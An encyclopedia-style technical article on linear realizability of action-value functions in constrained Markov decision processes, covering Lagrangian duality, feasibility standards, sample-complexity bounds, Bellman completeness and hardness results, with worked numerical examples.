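# Linear realizability of action-value functions in safe reinforcement learning

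## Constrained decision problems, action values and features

Linear realizability of action-value functions is an assumption in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience how to make a sequence of decisions. The assumption is that, for every way of behaving, a weighted sum of a fixed list of known quantities gives the long-run consequences of each action, up to a small error. Theorists need an assumption like this because realistic problems have far more situations than any learner can visit. In safe reinforcement learning, the learner must respect a constraint as well as collect reward, so theorists make the assumption for both the reward and the constraint.

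The usual setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, set out as follows. At each step the learner observes a state s and picks an action a. It collects a reward r(s,a) and a constraint signal c(s,a), both between 0 and 1, and the process moves to a random next state whose distribution depends on s and a alone. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks whatever arrives t steps later by γ^t, so every total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Write V_r^π for the expected discounted total of reward when π runs from the start state, and V_c^π for the expected discounted total of the constraint signal. The task is then to

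maximise V_r^π over all policies π, subject to V_c^π ≥ b,

where b is a fixed threshold. The signal c counts something desirable, say one point for each step at a safe distance from a person. Papers that count a cost and cap it state the same problem with the sign reversed.

Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, give the example of a wireless sensor network that transmits as fast as it can within a limit on average power. Tian and colleagues mention a language model that has to be helpful without doing harm. They also explain that adding two aims into a single reward requires a conversion factor, for instance between path length and risk, and that the right factor can be hard to determine.

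The action value Q_r^π(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward when the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Q_c^π(s,a) is the same quantity for the constraint signal. A learner that knows both can see how each action in a given state would affect the two totals, and therefore how to change its policy.

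### One state and two actions

In a simple example with γ = 0.9, the process always stays in a single state. A risky action gives reward 1 and constraint signal 0, a safe action gives reward 0 and constraint signal 1, and the threshold is b = 5. A policy here is a number p, the probability of taking the risky action at each step, and its discounted totals are V_r = 10p and V_c = 10(1 − p). The constraint V_c ≥ b holds when p ≤ 1/2. Since reward grows with p, the best policy has p = 1/2, which gives V_r = V_c = 5. Under that policy, the risky action has reward value 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and constraint value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the safe action has reward value 4.5 and constraint value 5.5.

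Fixing one action for the state does much worse. Always playing risky earns 10 and breaks the constraint; always playing safe meets the constraint and earns nothing. In a problem without constraints a learner loses nothing by considering only deterministic policies of this sort, whereas in a CMDP, as Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, note, it has to consider random ones. (A deterministic policy with a clock could come close. Alternating safe, risky, safe, risky yields a constraint total of about 5.26 and a reward of 4.74, but such a policy depends on more than the state.)

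The always-safe policy maximizes the constraint value, reaching V_c = 10, which is 5 above the threshold b. This margin, the largest any policy can achieve, is the Slater constant, ζ = max_π V_c^π − b. It appears in almost every bound on constrained learning.

### The constraint as a price

The Lagrangian combines the two totals into one objective,

L(π, λ) = V_r^π + λ(V_c^π − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ weights the constraint signal against the reward in L. In the corresponding game, one player chooses the policy to maximize L and an opponent chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy misses the threshold, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy meets the threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. So when the policy player moves first, the game has the same answer as the constrained problem.

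In the example, L = 10p(1 − λ) + 5λ. Suppose the opponent moves first. If λ is below 1, the best reply is to always take the risky action, which gives L = 10 − 5λ. If λ is above 1, the best reply is to always take the safe action, which gives L = 5λ. The opponent therefore minimizes L by choosing λ* = 1, where L = 5, the same as the reward of the best feasible policy. λ* is also the rate at which the best attainable reward falls as the threshold rises. For example, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 lowers that reward from 5 to 4.

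Strong duality means that the order of moves makes no difference. It is less obvious than the example suggests, because V_r^π and V_c^π are not in general concave in the policy. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with a change of variables. Let μ(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Both values are linear in μ, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, which has no duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for a general class of policies and, approximately, for policies with a sufficiently rich parametrization. Strong duality can fail outside the standard setting. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example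 in which the gap is zero for one fixed transition model but positive when the policy is evaluated under the worst model in a range.

Strong duality also limits how high the price can go. At λ* the largest value of L equals the optimal reward V_r*, so the policy π̃ that is best for the constraint alone cannot exceed it: V_r^π̃ + λ*ζ ≤ V_r*. Rearranging, Jain and colleagues obtain

λ* ≤ (V_r* − V_r^π̃)/ζ ≤ 1/(ζ(1−γ)).

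With ζ = 5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2, while the true λ* is 1. The bound is loose only because the last step replaces the actual reward difference, 5, with the largest possible one, 10. With b = 9.9, the Slater constant drops to 0.1 and the bound rises to 100, while λ* is still 1. Learning algorithms still rely on the bound because they have to keep λ in an interval [0, U] that contains λ*. Jain and colleagues set U to twice the bound, which gives U = 4 when ζ = 5.

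Knowing the right multiplier is not enough to identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that strong duality seems to make a constrained problem no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the search for that multiplier. In the one-state example, however, every policy gives L = 5 at λ* = 1, so a solver that maximises the reward r + λ*c may return the half-and-half policy, the always-safe policy or the always-risky policy.

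Repeated play approximates the half-and-half policy, although no single round produces it. The multiplier λ starts at 0. After each round, it rises by 0.12 times the shortfall in the constraint total or falls by 0.12 times the surplus. The first best reply is risky, with a shortfall of 5, so λ rises to 0.6. The reply is still risky, so λ rises to 1.2. The reply is then safe, with a surplus of 5, and λ falls back to 0.6. From there the two replies alternate, so 51 of the first 100 rounds are risky and 49 are safe. A mixture policy, which draws one of those 100 policies at random at the start and follows it to the end, has expected reward 5.1 and expected constraint total 4.9. The value of such a mixture is always the average of its members' values. Averaging the action probabilities state by state would not guarantee this in a larger problem, because changing behaviour at one state changes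 which states come next. Primal-dual algorithms, which alternate policy and multiplier updates in this way, therefore commonly return a mixture.

### What a bound on an expected total guarantees

A CMDP constrains the average total over runs but does not limit the total in each individual run. In the example, the half-and-half policy, which tosses a coin at every step, satisfies the constraint, and so does a single coin toss between always risky and always safe. With the single toss, half of all runs end with a constraint total of 10 and the other half with 0. With a fresh toss at every step, the totals cluster around 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.15, but half of them still fall below the threshold.

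This is one of seven meanings of "safe" that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state; others require the signal to stay within its limit at every step with probability one. They attribute the popularity of the expected total to its having the same structure as the reward objective, so for any fixed λ the Lagrangian is the value of an ordinary problem with reward r + λc, up to a constant. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives minimum distances to obstacles and limits on drug dosage as examples of constraints that apply at every step, which are considerably harder to learn under.

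The chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap of 0.01 on the expected undiscounted count also caps the chance at 1%. A 1% cap on the chance does not guarantee an expected count of 0.01 or less. For example, a robot that gets stuck in an unsafe region for 20 steps in 1% of episodes, and is otherwise safe, meets the cap on the chance but has an expected count of 0.2. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that a constraint on a suitable cumulative cost can imply a probability constraint without being equivalent to it. Kushwaha and Biron (2025, revised 2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that many CMDP algorithms do not by themselves keep each trajectory inside the safe set.

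When safety must hold at every step, engineers often put a safety filter between the policy and the machine to replace dangerous actions before they take effect. Such filters can guarantee that the resulting system is safe, but, as Mestres and colleagues point out, they do not directly find the best policy under the constraint. The CMDP is well suited to a power budget or a tolerable average rate of harm, but it is a proxy when the goal is to avoid collisions. How good a proxy it is depends on the choice of signal and threshold.

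### Feasibility and access to data

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities must estimate them, or the values that depend on them, from samples. It can therefore expect to find only a nearly optimal policy, for which the literature uses two standards. Write V_r* for the best reward that any feasible policy attains and ε for the permitted error. Both standards require V_r^π ≥ V_r* − ε. Relaxed feasibility also lets the policy miss the threshold b by up to ε, so that V_c^π ≥ b − ε, while strict feasibility requires V_c^π ≥ b. The mixture of 100 rounds, with its constraint total of 4.9, satisfies the relaxed constraint for ε = 0.1 but not the strict one. An algorithm can meet the strict standard by aiming for a threshold somewhat above b and accepting a somewhat lower reward.

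Vaswani and colleagues compared how many samples relaxed and strict feasibility require in a problem with S states and A actions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, relaxed feasibility takes SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, the same as learning without a constraint. Strict feasibility takes SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²), and they proved a matching lower bound, so no method can avoid the dependence on ζ. The ratio of the two is 1/((1−γ)²ζ²). With γ = 0.9, this ratio is 4 when ζ = 5 and 400 when ζ = 0.5.

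These counts assume that the learner can sample wherever it likes, and theorists distinguish three kinds of access:

- With a generative model, the learner may name any state-action pair and receive a random next state, as in a simulator that one can set to any configuration.
- With local access, it may restart the simulator only from states it has already visited, as with save points in a game.
- With online access, it sees only what happens along real episodes from the start state, like a robot in the field.

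For problems small enough to tabulate, having only online access, the weakest kind, adds little difficulty. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that achieving relaxed feasibility with online access is as easy as unconstrained online learning, and that achieving strict feasibility with online access is as easy as achieving it with samples from arbitrary state-action pairs.

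### Large state spaces and features

The factor S in these bounds is manageable for a board with a few hundred squares. But if a state consists of 30 on-off sensor readings, there are more than a billion states, and with two actions a table of action values has over two billion entries. Almost every state the learner meets will be new, and if it treats the entries as unrelated, it learns nothing about a state from neighbouring ones. The learner therefore has to generalise, which means inferring values at unseen states from values at states it has seen.

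A feature map φ supplies the link between them. It is a known function that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. For the sensor problem φ might list a constant and the 30 readings, in one block of 31 places for each action, which makes d = 62. A linear estimate of an action value is a weighted sum of these numbers,

Q^π(s,a) ≈ θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a).

The features are fixed, but the weights θ change with the policy and are different for the reward and the constraint. Fitting 62 weights gives the learner a prediction for all two billion pairs.

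Features can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. When the rewards, constraint signals and transition probabilities are all linear in φ, a strong condition called linear CMDP, Liu and colleagues reach relaxed feasibility with about d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples from a generative model, regardless of the number of states. For the sensor problem with γ = 0.9, this is about 50,000 times fewer than the tabular bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

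Savings of this size depend on features that fit the action values. As Jain and colleagues observe, giving every state-action pair its own feature always makes the fit perfect, but then d = SA and there is no saving over a table. At the other extreme, the one-state example could have a single feature that equals 1 for both actions. The best weight for the half-and-half policy is then 5, which misses the true reward values, 5.5 and 4.5, by 0.5 each. The error is the same for every policy and for the constraint values, because the values of the two actions always differ by exactly 1. Although 0.5 is a modest error on a scale from 0 to 10, it removes the entire difference between the estimates for the risky action and the safe one. Linear realizability is the assumption that a feature map of manageable length keeps this error, ω, small for all policies at once.

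## What the linearity assumption says and how strong it is

Write ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩ for the weighted sum of the features with weights θ. The assumption goes by the name q^π-realizability. As Tian and colleagues state it, there are a bound B > 0 and a feature error ω ≥ 0 such that every policy π has a weight vector θ_r^π for the reward and a weight vector θ_c^π for the constraint, both of length at most B, with

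|Q_r^π(s,a) − ⟨θ_r^π, φ(s,a)⟩| ≤ ω and |Q_c^π(s,a) − ⟨θ_c^π, φ(s,a)⟩| ≤ ω

at every state-action pair (s,a). "Every policy" means every rule that sets the action probabilities from the current state alone. Jain and colleagues put no bound on the weights and write the condition for the reward as

inf_θ max_(s,a) |Q_r^π(s,a) − ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩| ≤ ω for every π,

with the same line for the constraint.

The weights may depend on the policy, but for a given policy the same weights must work for every state-action pair. In the one-state example, suppose each action has its own feature. The policy that chooses the risky action with probability p then has reward weights 1 + 9p and 9p, and constraint weights 9 − 9p and 10 − 9p.

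This is a strong assumption with only 62 features. The sensor problem has 2 to the power 2³⁰ deterministic policies. Each has its own table of action values, and all the tables must lie within ω of the same 62-dimensional space. The maximum over pairs makes the assumption stricter still, because a single combination of readings whose values are far from the fit raises ω for the whole problem, even if no sensible policy would ever produce that combination.

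The bound B excludes fits that need impractically precise weights. Suppose two features differ by one millionth of a quantity x that matters. Weights of one million and minus one million recover x exactly, so ω may be zero, but any small error in estimating those weights swamps the prediction. Doubling every feature halves the weights, so B is meaningful only with a limit on the length of the feature vectors. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026), for example, assumes features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most √d·H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Like Tian and colleagues, Ke, Zhang and Wang fit the weights by a regression that penalises long weight vectors, and the penalty biases the fit more when the true weights are long. Jain and colleagues use a regression without a penalty, so they do not need B.

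Jain and colleagues credit the assumption to *POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019), which studied problems without constraints. Its algorithm follows one policy per phase and estimates that policy's action values. It then moves to a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the summed past estimates. The analysis assumes that after τ steps the estimate has an error of ε₀ plus a term of order √(d/τ). More data shrinks the second term but not ε₀, the worst-case approximation error. Over T steps, the total shortfall against the best policy is then at most of order T^(3/4) + ε₀T, so the bound on the average shortfall per step levels off at about ε₀.

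The original condition was milder in one respect. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues weighted the error at each state-action pair by how often the policy visits it in the long run, so a poor fit at rarely visited pairs counted for little. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX*, a follow-up from the same year (2019), notes that the error in a fixed norm may be hard to control when policies strongly influence which parts of the state space they visit. A policy that avoids a region gathers no data there, but a later policy may visit it. Because ω takes the maximum error over all pairs, a small ω means the error is small under any weighting.

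### The combined value

Primal-dual algorithms improve the policy with respect to Q_r^π + λQ_c^π, which is the action value of π for the single reward r + λc. The natural weights for it are θ_r^π + λθ_c^π, and the triangle inequality gives

|Q_r^π + λQ_c^π − ⟨θ_r^π + λθ_c^π, φ⟩| ≤ ω + λω = (1 + λ)ω

at every pair. So the combined value is also linear in φ, with weights of length at most (1 + λ)B. A designer can therefore borrow methods for unconstrained problems, at the price of a feature error that grows with the multiplier. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, Jain and colleagues' choice of U is 10, and a feature error of 0.01 can become 0.11. With ζ = 0.1, U is 200 and the same features can be off by 2.01.

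The range of the combined value also grows by the factor 1 + λ, so the error relative to that range is no larger than before. The larger absolute error still matters because the learner's loss of reward is measured on the original scale from 0 to 10.

The bound is tight when the reward and constraint signals coincide, since the combined value is then (1 + λ) times the reward value. In other problems the errors can cancel. In the one-state example with its single constant feature, ω = 0.5. Under the half-and-half policy with λ = 1, the combined value of both actions is 10, so the constant feature fits perfectly. With λ = 4, the combined values are 23.5 and 26.5, so the best fit is off by 1.5, while the bound is 2.5. A learner cannot rely on this cancellation, and even a perfect fit to the sum would not be enough, because the learner needs the constraint value by itself to update λ. Tian and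 colleagues therefore estimate the two action values separately and then add them.

Both fits must use the same feature map. This requirement is mild when good features exist for each, because a designer with d₁ features for the reward and d₂ for the constraint can combine them into one map with d₁ + d₂ features. However, a map chosen only for the reward may be useless for the constraint, as the three-state example below shows.

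### Linearity of the optimal values only

A problem without constraints has a policy that is best from every state, and Q* denotes that policy's action values. Under q^π-realizability, Q* is linear within ω because the assumption covers every policy, including the best one. A weaker assumption would require only Q* to be linear within ω. Its appeal is that Q* would take only d numbers to store, and a learner who knew Q* could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

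Those numbers are hard to find because the learner can only sample the returns of policies it can follow, and it does not know the optimal one. If the action values of other policies need not be linear, a linear regression on their returns has no justification. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, report a lower bound from 2020 showing that even when Q* is exactly linear, a planner may need a number of simulator calls exponential in the smaller of the horizon H and the dimension d. The hard instances have exponentially many actions. Ke and colleagues list positive results under extra conditions, such as when the system is fully deterministic. They also list results for systems in which the best action beats the second best by a fixed margin, provided the learner either faces deterministic transitions from a fixed start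 or can return to visited states in a simulator.

Constrained problems give another reason to consider action-value functions other than Q*. As the one-state example showed, the optimal combined values at the right multiplier do not determine the right policy. A primal-dual algorithm also needs the constraint value of each policy it tries, and most of these policies are not optimal for any objective.

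The assumption can instead be that the optimal state value V*(s), the best expected total reward from state s, is linear in features of the state alone. V* need not be linear when Q* is, because V* is a maximum over actions. Suppose a task ends after one action, each state is a number x between −1 and 1, and the two actions give rewards (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The action values are linear under every policy, with features (1, x) for the first action and (1, −x) for the second. But V* is (1 + |x|)/2, which has a kink at zero and so is not a weighted sum of 1 and x.

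If V* is linear, the number of simulator calls a planner needs depends heavily on the number of actions, A. TensorPlan, an algorithm by Weisz and colleagues, keeps a set of candidate weight vectors and picks the one that predicts the highest value at the start. It then tests by simulation whether the predictions are consistent with the values of some policy, and uses each failed test to shrink the set. A product construction turns the tests into linear equations in d^A dimensions, so without noise at most about d^A tests can fail. The total number of simulator calls is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the permitted loss. This number is manageable for two actions but infeasible for fifty. In a related setting with an infinite horizon and undiscounted total cost, Weisz and colleagues proved that a planner may need on the order of 2^min(d, A/2)/d calls in navigation tasks where the number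 of actions grows in proportion to d.

They left open whether computing time could stay polynomial along with the number of calls. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, cite later lower bounds on computing time under linearity of the optimal values, first quasi-polynomial (growing faster than any polynomial) and then exponential.

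All of these lower bounds apply to constrained problems as well, since an unconstrained problem is a CMDP whose constraint every policy meets.

By contrast, when action-value functions are linear for all policies, *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that comes within about √d·ω/(1−γ) of the optimal value, using about d/((1−γ)⁴ω²) simulator calls with local access. Tian and colleagues showed that a polynomial number of calls also suffices for CMDPs, which they believe is the first such result under this assumption. Learning from real episodes alone is harder. For stochastic transitions, the known methods either solve intractable optimisation problems or rely on an oracle for a problem that may be NP-hard.

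### Bellman completeness and a three-state example

Value iteration suggests a different requirement. That method starts from some guess f of the optimal action values and replaces it by its Bellman backup,

(𝒯f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[max_a′ f(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the random next state. It then repeats the step. Linear Bellman completeness is the condition that whenever f is linear in φ, its backup is linear in φ too. Exact completeness implies that Q* is linear, because repeated backups converge to Q* and never leave the linear functions. Ke and colleagues summarise what theorists know about learning under it. A polynomial number of samples suffices, but the general algorithm has to solve intractable optimisation problems. Efficient algorithms exist when the learner can explore all feature directions, when transitions are deterministic, or when the number of actions is constant.

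Completeness does not follow from q^π-realizability, and Ke and colleagues give a three-state example. State s₁ has actions a₁ and a₂, while s₂ and s₃ have only one action, a₃. The features are

φ(s₁,a₁) = φ(s₁,a₂) = (1,0,0), φ(s₂,a₃) = (0,1,0), φ(s₃,a₃) = (0,0,1).

Suppose a₁ leads to s₂ and a₂ leads to s₃, both with reward 0, and a₃ gives reward 1 in either s₂ or s₃ and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, under every policy, both actions in s₁ have value 0.9 and a₃ has value 1 in both s₂ and s₃. The weights (0.9, 1, 1) fit these values exactly, so ω = 0.

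The linear function f with weights (0, 1, 0) equals 1 at s₂ and 0 at s₃. Its backup at s₁ is 0.9 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. Those two state-action pairs have the same features, so any linear function gives them the same value. Even the best shared value, 0.45, is off by 0.45 on each, so completeness fails. Realizability still holds because f is not the action-value function of any policy, since no policy earns less in s₃ than in s₂. Algorithms of the policy-iteration type estimate only the values of actual policies and never have to represent the backup of such an f. Value iteration may well have to, for instance after a noisy estimate at s₃.

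Suppose the example also has a constraint signal that is 1 at the safe state s₂ and 0 everywhere else. The constraint value is 0.9 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. The two actions have the same features, so ω for the constraint is 0.45, even though the fit to the reward is perfect. Features that merge actions of equal reward can make a safe action indistinguishable from an unsafe one.

The example also shows that adding a feature can destroy completeness. Two features, one equal to 1 at both pairs in s₁ and the other equal to 1 at both s₂ and s₃, give a complete map, since the backup of a function with weights (θ₁, θ₂) has weights (0.9θ₂, 1). Adding a third feature that equals 1 only at s₂ destroys completeness. The learner can then express everything that Ke and colleagues' three features can, including f, but it cannot express the backup of f. A fourth feature that separates a₁ from a₂ in s₁ restores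 completeness, because each pair's value can then be set independently. A new feature can have either effect because it enlarges both the set of functions whose backups must be linear and the set of functions available to fit them.

Adding features can break completeness but not realizability. The functions to fit are the action values of all policies, which depend only on the decision problem. If a fit exists with d features, it still exists with d + 1, because the new weight can be zero, and neither ω nor the norm of the weight vector grows. Ke and colleagues, who credit the observation about completeness to Chen and Jiang (2019), consider this a practical advantage, since modern systems use networks with billions of parameters and nobody can select their features one by one. However, the number of samples and the amplification of ω both increase with d.

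States s₂ and s₃ have only one action each because a second action could break linearity. Suppose s₂ had another action that paid 0. Changing the policy at s₂ would then move the value of a₁ in s₁ from 0.9 to 0, but leave the value of a₂ at 0.9, since a₂ never leads to s₂. The two pairs have the same features, so no weights could fit both values. More generally, suppose the features of one pair are a weighted sum of the features of several others, and none of those others ever leads to a certain state s′. Under exact linearity, changing the policy at s′ cannot affect the value of the first pair either. If that pair does lead to s′, all actions at s′ must be equally good. Ke and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result and use it to show that their algorithm loses little at states where it has little data. Realizability for all policies thus restricts the transitions as well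 as the values, though less severely than the linear MDP assumption does. A linear MDP satisfies realizability when the features and rewards are linear in the required sense.

### For which policies it must hold

The 2022 definition by Weisz and colleagues takes the worst case over deterministic policies only. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to taking it over all policies, which matters because the solution of a CMDP is usually random. Randomising at one state s affects the values elsewhere only through the value of s itself, so the action values move along a straight line between those of two policies that are deterministic at s. Repeating this state by state shows that the action values of any random policy are an average of those of deterministic policies, and the same average of their weight vectors fits them to within ω. The same argument covers mixture policies.

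Weisz and colleagues warn that including policies that change their rule over time may increase the error drastically. An earlier method reduced the build-up of error in policy iteration by following successive policies one after another in time. They designed their own algorithm to return a stationary policy partly to avoid combining policies in this way.

A learner never evaluates all stationary policies, so one may ask whether the assumption could cover fewer. Tian and colleagues update the policy by multiplying each action probability by the exponential of η times the estimated combined value and rescaling, where η is a step size. If the first policy is uniform and the estimates are linear in φ, then after K rounds

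π_K(a|s) ∝ exp(η⟨Σ_k(θ_r^k + λ_kθ_c^k), φ(s,a)⟩),

where k runs over the rounds so far. However large K is, d numbers specify the policy. Policies of this form are called softmax policies. (Tian and colleagues also clip their estimates to the possible range, so their policies can leave this family.) Jain and colleagues' general bound needs accurate action values only for the policies that the algorithm produces, and makes no such demand of the optimal policy. It therefore looks reasonable to require linearity for softmax policies and drop the rest.

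Karimi and Tan study assumptions of this kind, which they call partial q^π-realizability. They fix a set of policies Π, assume that the action values of every policy in Π are exactly linear in features φ, and seek a policy nearly as good as the best in Π. They first take Π to be the greedy policies, which choose the action with the highest score ⟨θ′, φ′(s,a)⟩ for some vector θ′, and then the softmax policies built from the same scores. The policy features φ′ are separate from φ.

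For the greedy set, reaching a loss of ε ≤ 0.05 is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the two feature dimensions and the horizon unless P = NP. The result for the softmax set relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, under which even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical clauses. If it holds, then for small enough ε no randomised algorithm with error probability 1/10 can succeed in time exp(o(d^(1/3)/polylog(d^(1/3)))), so the required time is exponential in the cube root of d, apart from logarithmic factors.

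The proof for greedy policies turns a logical formula with n variables into a decision problem. At step h the learner sets variable x_h to true or false, and the only reward comes at the end and is the fraction of clauses the assignment satisfies. For the formula (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), six of the eight assignments earn 1. The other two, false-true-false and true-false-true, earn 1/2. The policy features φ′ contain only the step number and the action, so a greedy policy sets each variable the same way whatever happened before. Because its later choices are fixed, the final reward is linear in features φ that record which clauses the learner has already satisfied and which are still open. A nearly optimal policy would yield a nearly optimal assignment, which is NP-hard to find.

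A general policy in this problem may choose x₃ based on x₁ and x₂, and then one weight vector per step may not fit its action values. The hardness result is therefore compatible with the efficient algorithms for full q^π-realizability. The result concerns computing time. Karimi and Tan give the learner a generative model and do not show that the learner needs exponentially many samples.

The separation between φ′ and φ limits what the result implies for primal-dual methods. These methods add multiples of φ to the scores, so on Karimi and Tan's instances they would soon leave the set Π on which linearity holds. The policies they visit belong to the family with φ′ = φ, a case Karimi and Tan leave open. If a suitable core set is given in advance, as Jain and colleagues assume, their argument for the softmax updates needs linearity only on this family. Without a core set, the learner must still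 find pairs that cover the feature space of a very large problem, and algorithms that find them during learning may use policies outside the family.

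## Why features with small error are expected to exist

When values range from 0 to 10, a single constant feature satisfies the assumption with ω = 5, because every value is within 5 of the midpoint. Using one feature per state-action pair gives ω = 0. Every problem therefore has a feature map with some ω, and the assumption is restrictive only when ω and d are both small. Realizability is the condition that the true model or value function lies in the learner's chosen class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the "universally adopted assumption" of work that uses function approximation for large state spaces.

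Researchers who study constrained problems say little about why ω should be small. Jain and colleagues note only that the assumption includes the tabular case. Tian and colleagues say their assumption is more general than that of most earlier work on constrained problems with large state spaces, because it requires only the values to be linear, not the transitions. Both remarks show that the assumption covers problems theorists could already handle, but they don't give a designer with a new problem reason to expect that 16 good features exist for it. That reason has to come from how the system moves from state to state.

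### Linear transitions

Suppose the 30 sensor readings come from a machine. Each action puts the machine into one of 16 conditions, with probabilities φ₁(s,a), …, φ₁₆(s,a) that depend on the current readings and the action. The condition alone then determines the distribution of the next readings. If v_k is the expected value of the next state under condition k when the learner follows π, the expected value of the next state is φ₁v₁ + … + φ₁₆v₁₆. The policy affects this sum only through the 16 numbers v₁, …, v₁₆, even though there are a billion possible combinations of readings.

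A linear MDP generalises this. Its rewards are r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩ and its transition probabilities are P(s′|s,a) = ⟨μ(s′), φ(s,a)⟩, where neither θ nor the vectors μ(s′) depend on the policy. Write V_r^π(s′) for the expected total reward from s′ onwards. Then

Q_r^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_r^π(s′) = ⟨θ + γ Σ_s′ μ(s′) V_r^π(s′), φ(s,a)⟩.

The policy appears only in the weights, so the same features fit every policy's action-value function exactly and ω = 0. The derivation holds for any π, even one that switches actions erratically.

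An approximate version follows in the same way. Suppose that at every pair the linear formula for the reward is off by at most ξ_r, and that the errors in the transition probabilities, added up over all next states without regard to sign, come to at most ξ_P. The reward error contributes ξ_r. Since no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), the transition error changes the expected next value by at most ξ_P/(1−γ), and discounting multiplies this by γ. Hence

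ω ≤ ξ_r + γξ_P/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, the factor on ξ_P is 9, so ω = 0.01 follows if both errors are at most 0.001. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the ξ_P term halves, because one can subtract the midpoint 5 from all values before applying the argument. The transition error enters only once because the formula uses the true values V_r^π. If a planner computed values inside the approximate model, the error would compound from step to step and grow by roughly another factor of 1/(1−γ).

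Exactly linear transitions are rare because they require the table of transition probabilities, with one row per state-action pair and one column per next state, to have rank at most d. If each of the 30 readings flips independently with a probability other than one half, the table has rank 2³⁰, so no map with fewer than a billion features makes the transitions linear. The values may still be linear when the transitions are not. In Ke and colleagues' three-state example, a₁ and a₂ have the same features but lead to different states, so the transitions are not linear in φ, yet ω = 0 for the reward. However, without linear transitions, the derivation no longer guarantees a fit for every policy, so the guarantee has to come from something else.

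### Smooth values and rough policies

In many physical problems the state consists of positions and speeds, and nearby states should have similar values. A designer can divide the state space into cells and give each cell its own feature. If a value function depends on one variable between 0 and 1 and its slope never exceeds 10, a cell of width h leaves an error of at most 5h, so ω = 0.01 needs 500 cells. With four variables and the same limit on how fast the value changes, it needs 500⁴, or about 60 billion, cells. With k variables and d features, the error falls in proportion to d^(−1/k).

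This calculation assumes that the values of all policies are smooth, which does not follow from smooth rewards and smooth motion. For example, suppose the state is a position x between 0 and 1 that never changes, and at every position action A gives reward 1 and action B gives reward 0. A policy can choose A and B on alternating, arbitrarily thin intervals of x. Its value is then 10 where it chooses A and 0 where it chooses B, and the action value of A is 10 on the first set of intervals and 1 on the second.

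No finite feature map can fit the action values of all such policies with small error. Given d features, any d + 1 positions have linearly dependent feature vectors for the rewarded action a, so there are numbers u_i, not all zero, with Σu_iφ(x_i,a) = 0. Consider one policy that takes a exactly where u_i is positive and another that does the opposite. At position x_i, the first policy's value for a minus the second's is 9 if u_i is positive and −9 if it is negative, so the differences weighted by u_i add up to 9Σ|u_i|. If both policies had linear fits within ω, the fits would cancel in this sum, so the sum would be at most 2ωΣ|u_i|. Therefore ω is at least 4.5 for any d, and two features, one constant for each action, are enough to achieve 4.5.

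This learning problem is trivial because the same action is best in every state. The two constant features are Bellman complete, because the backup of a function with weights (θ₁, θ₂) has weights (1 + 0.9m, 0.9m), where m is the larger of θ₁ and θ₂. Completeness therefore does not imply q^π-realizability, and the three-state example showed that the converse also fails. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* describes completeness as the stronger condition, but only relative to realizability of the optimal values, not of the values of all policies.

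Randomness in the motion removes the difficulty. If the interval is closed into a loop and each step moves the learner to a random point in a window of width w around its current position, the expected next value is an average over the window. However thin the stripes are, this average changes at a rate of at most 10/w, and the action values at a rate of at most 9/w. With w = 0.1, 4,500 cells for each action reduce ω to 0.01. If the window is the whole loop, the average is the same everywhere and two features fit the action values exactly.

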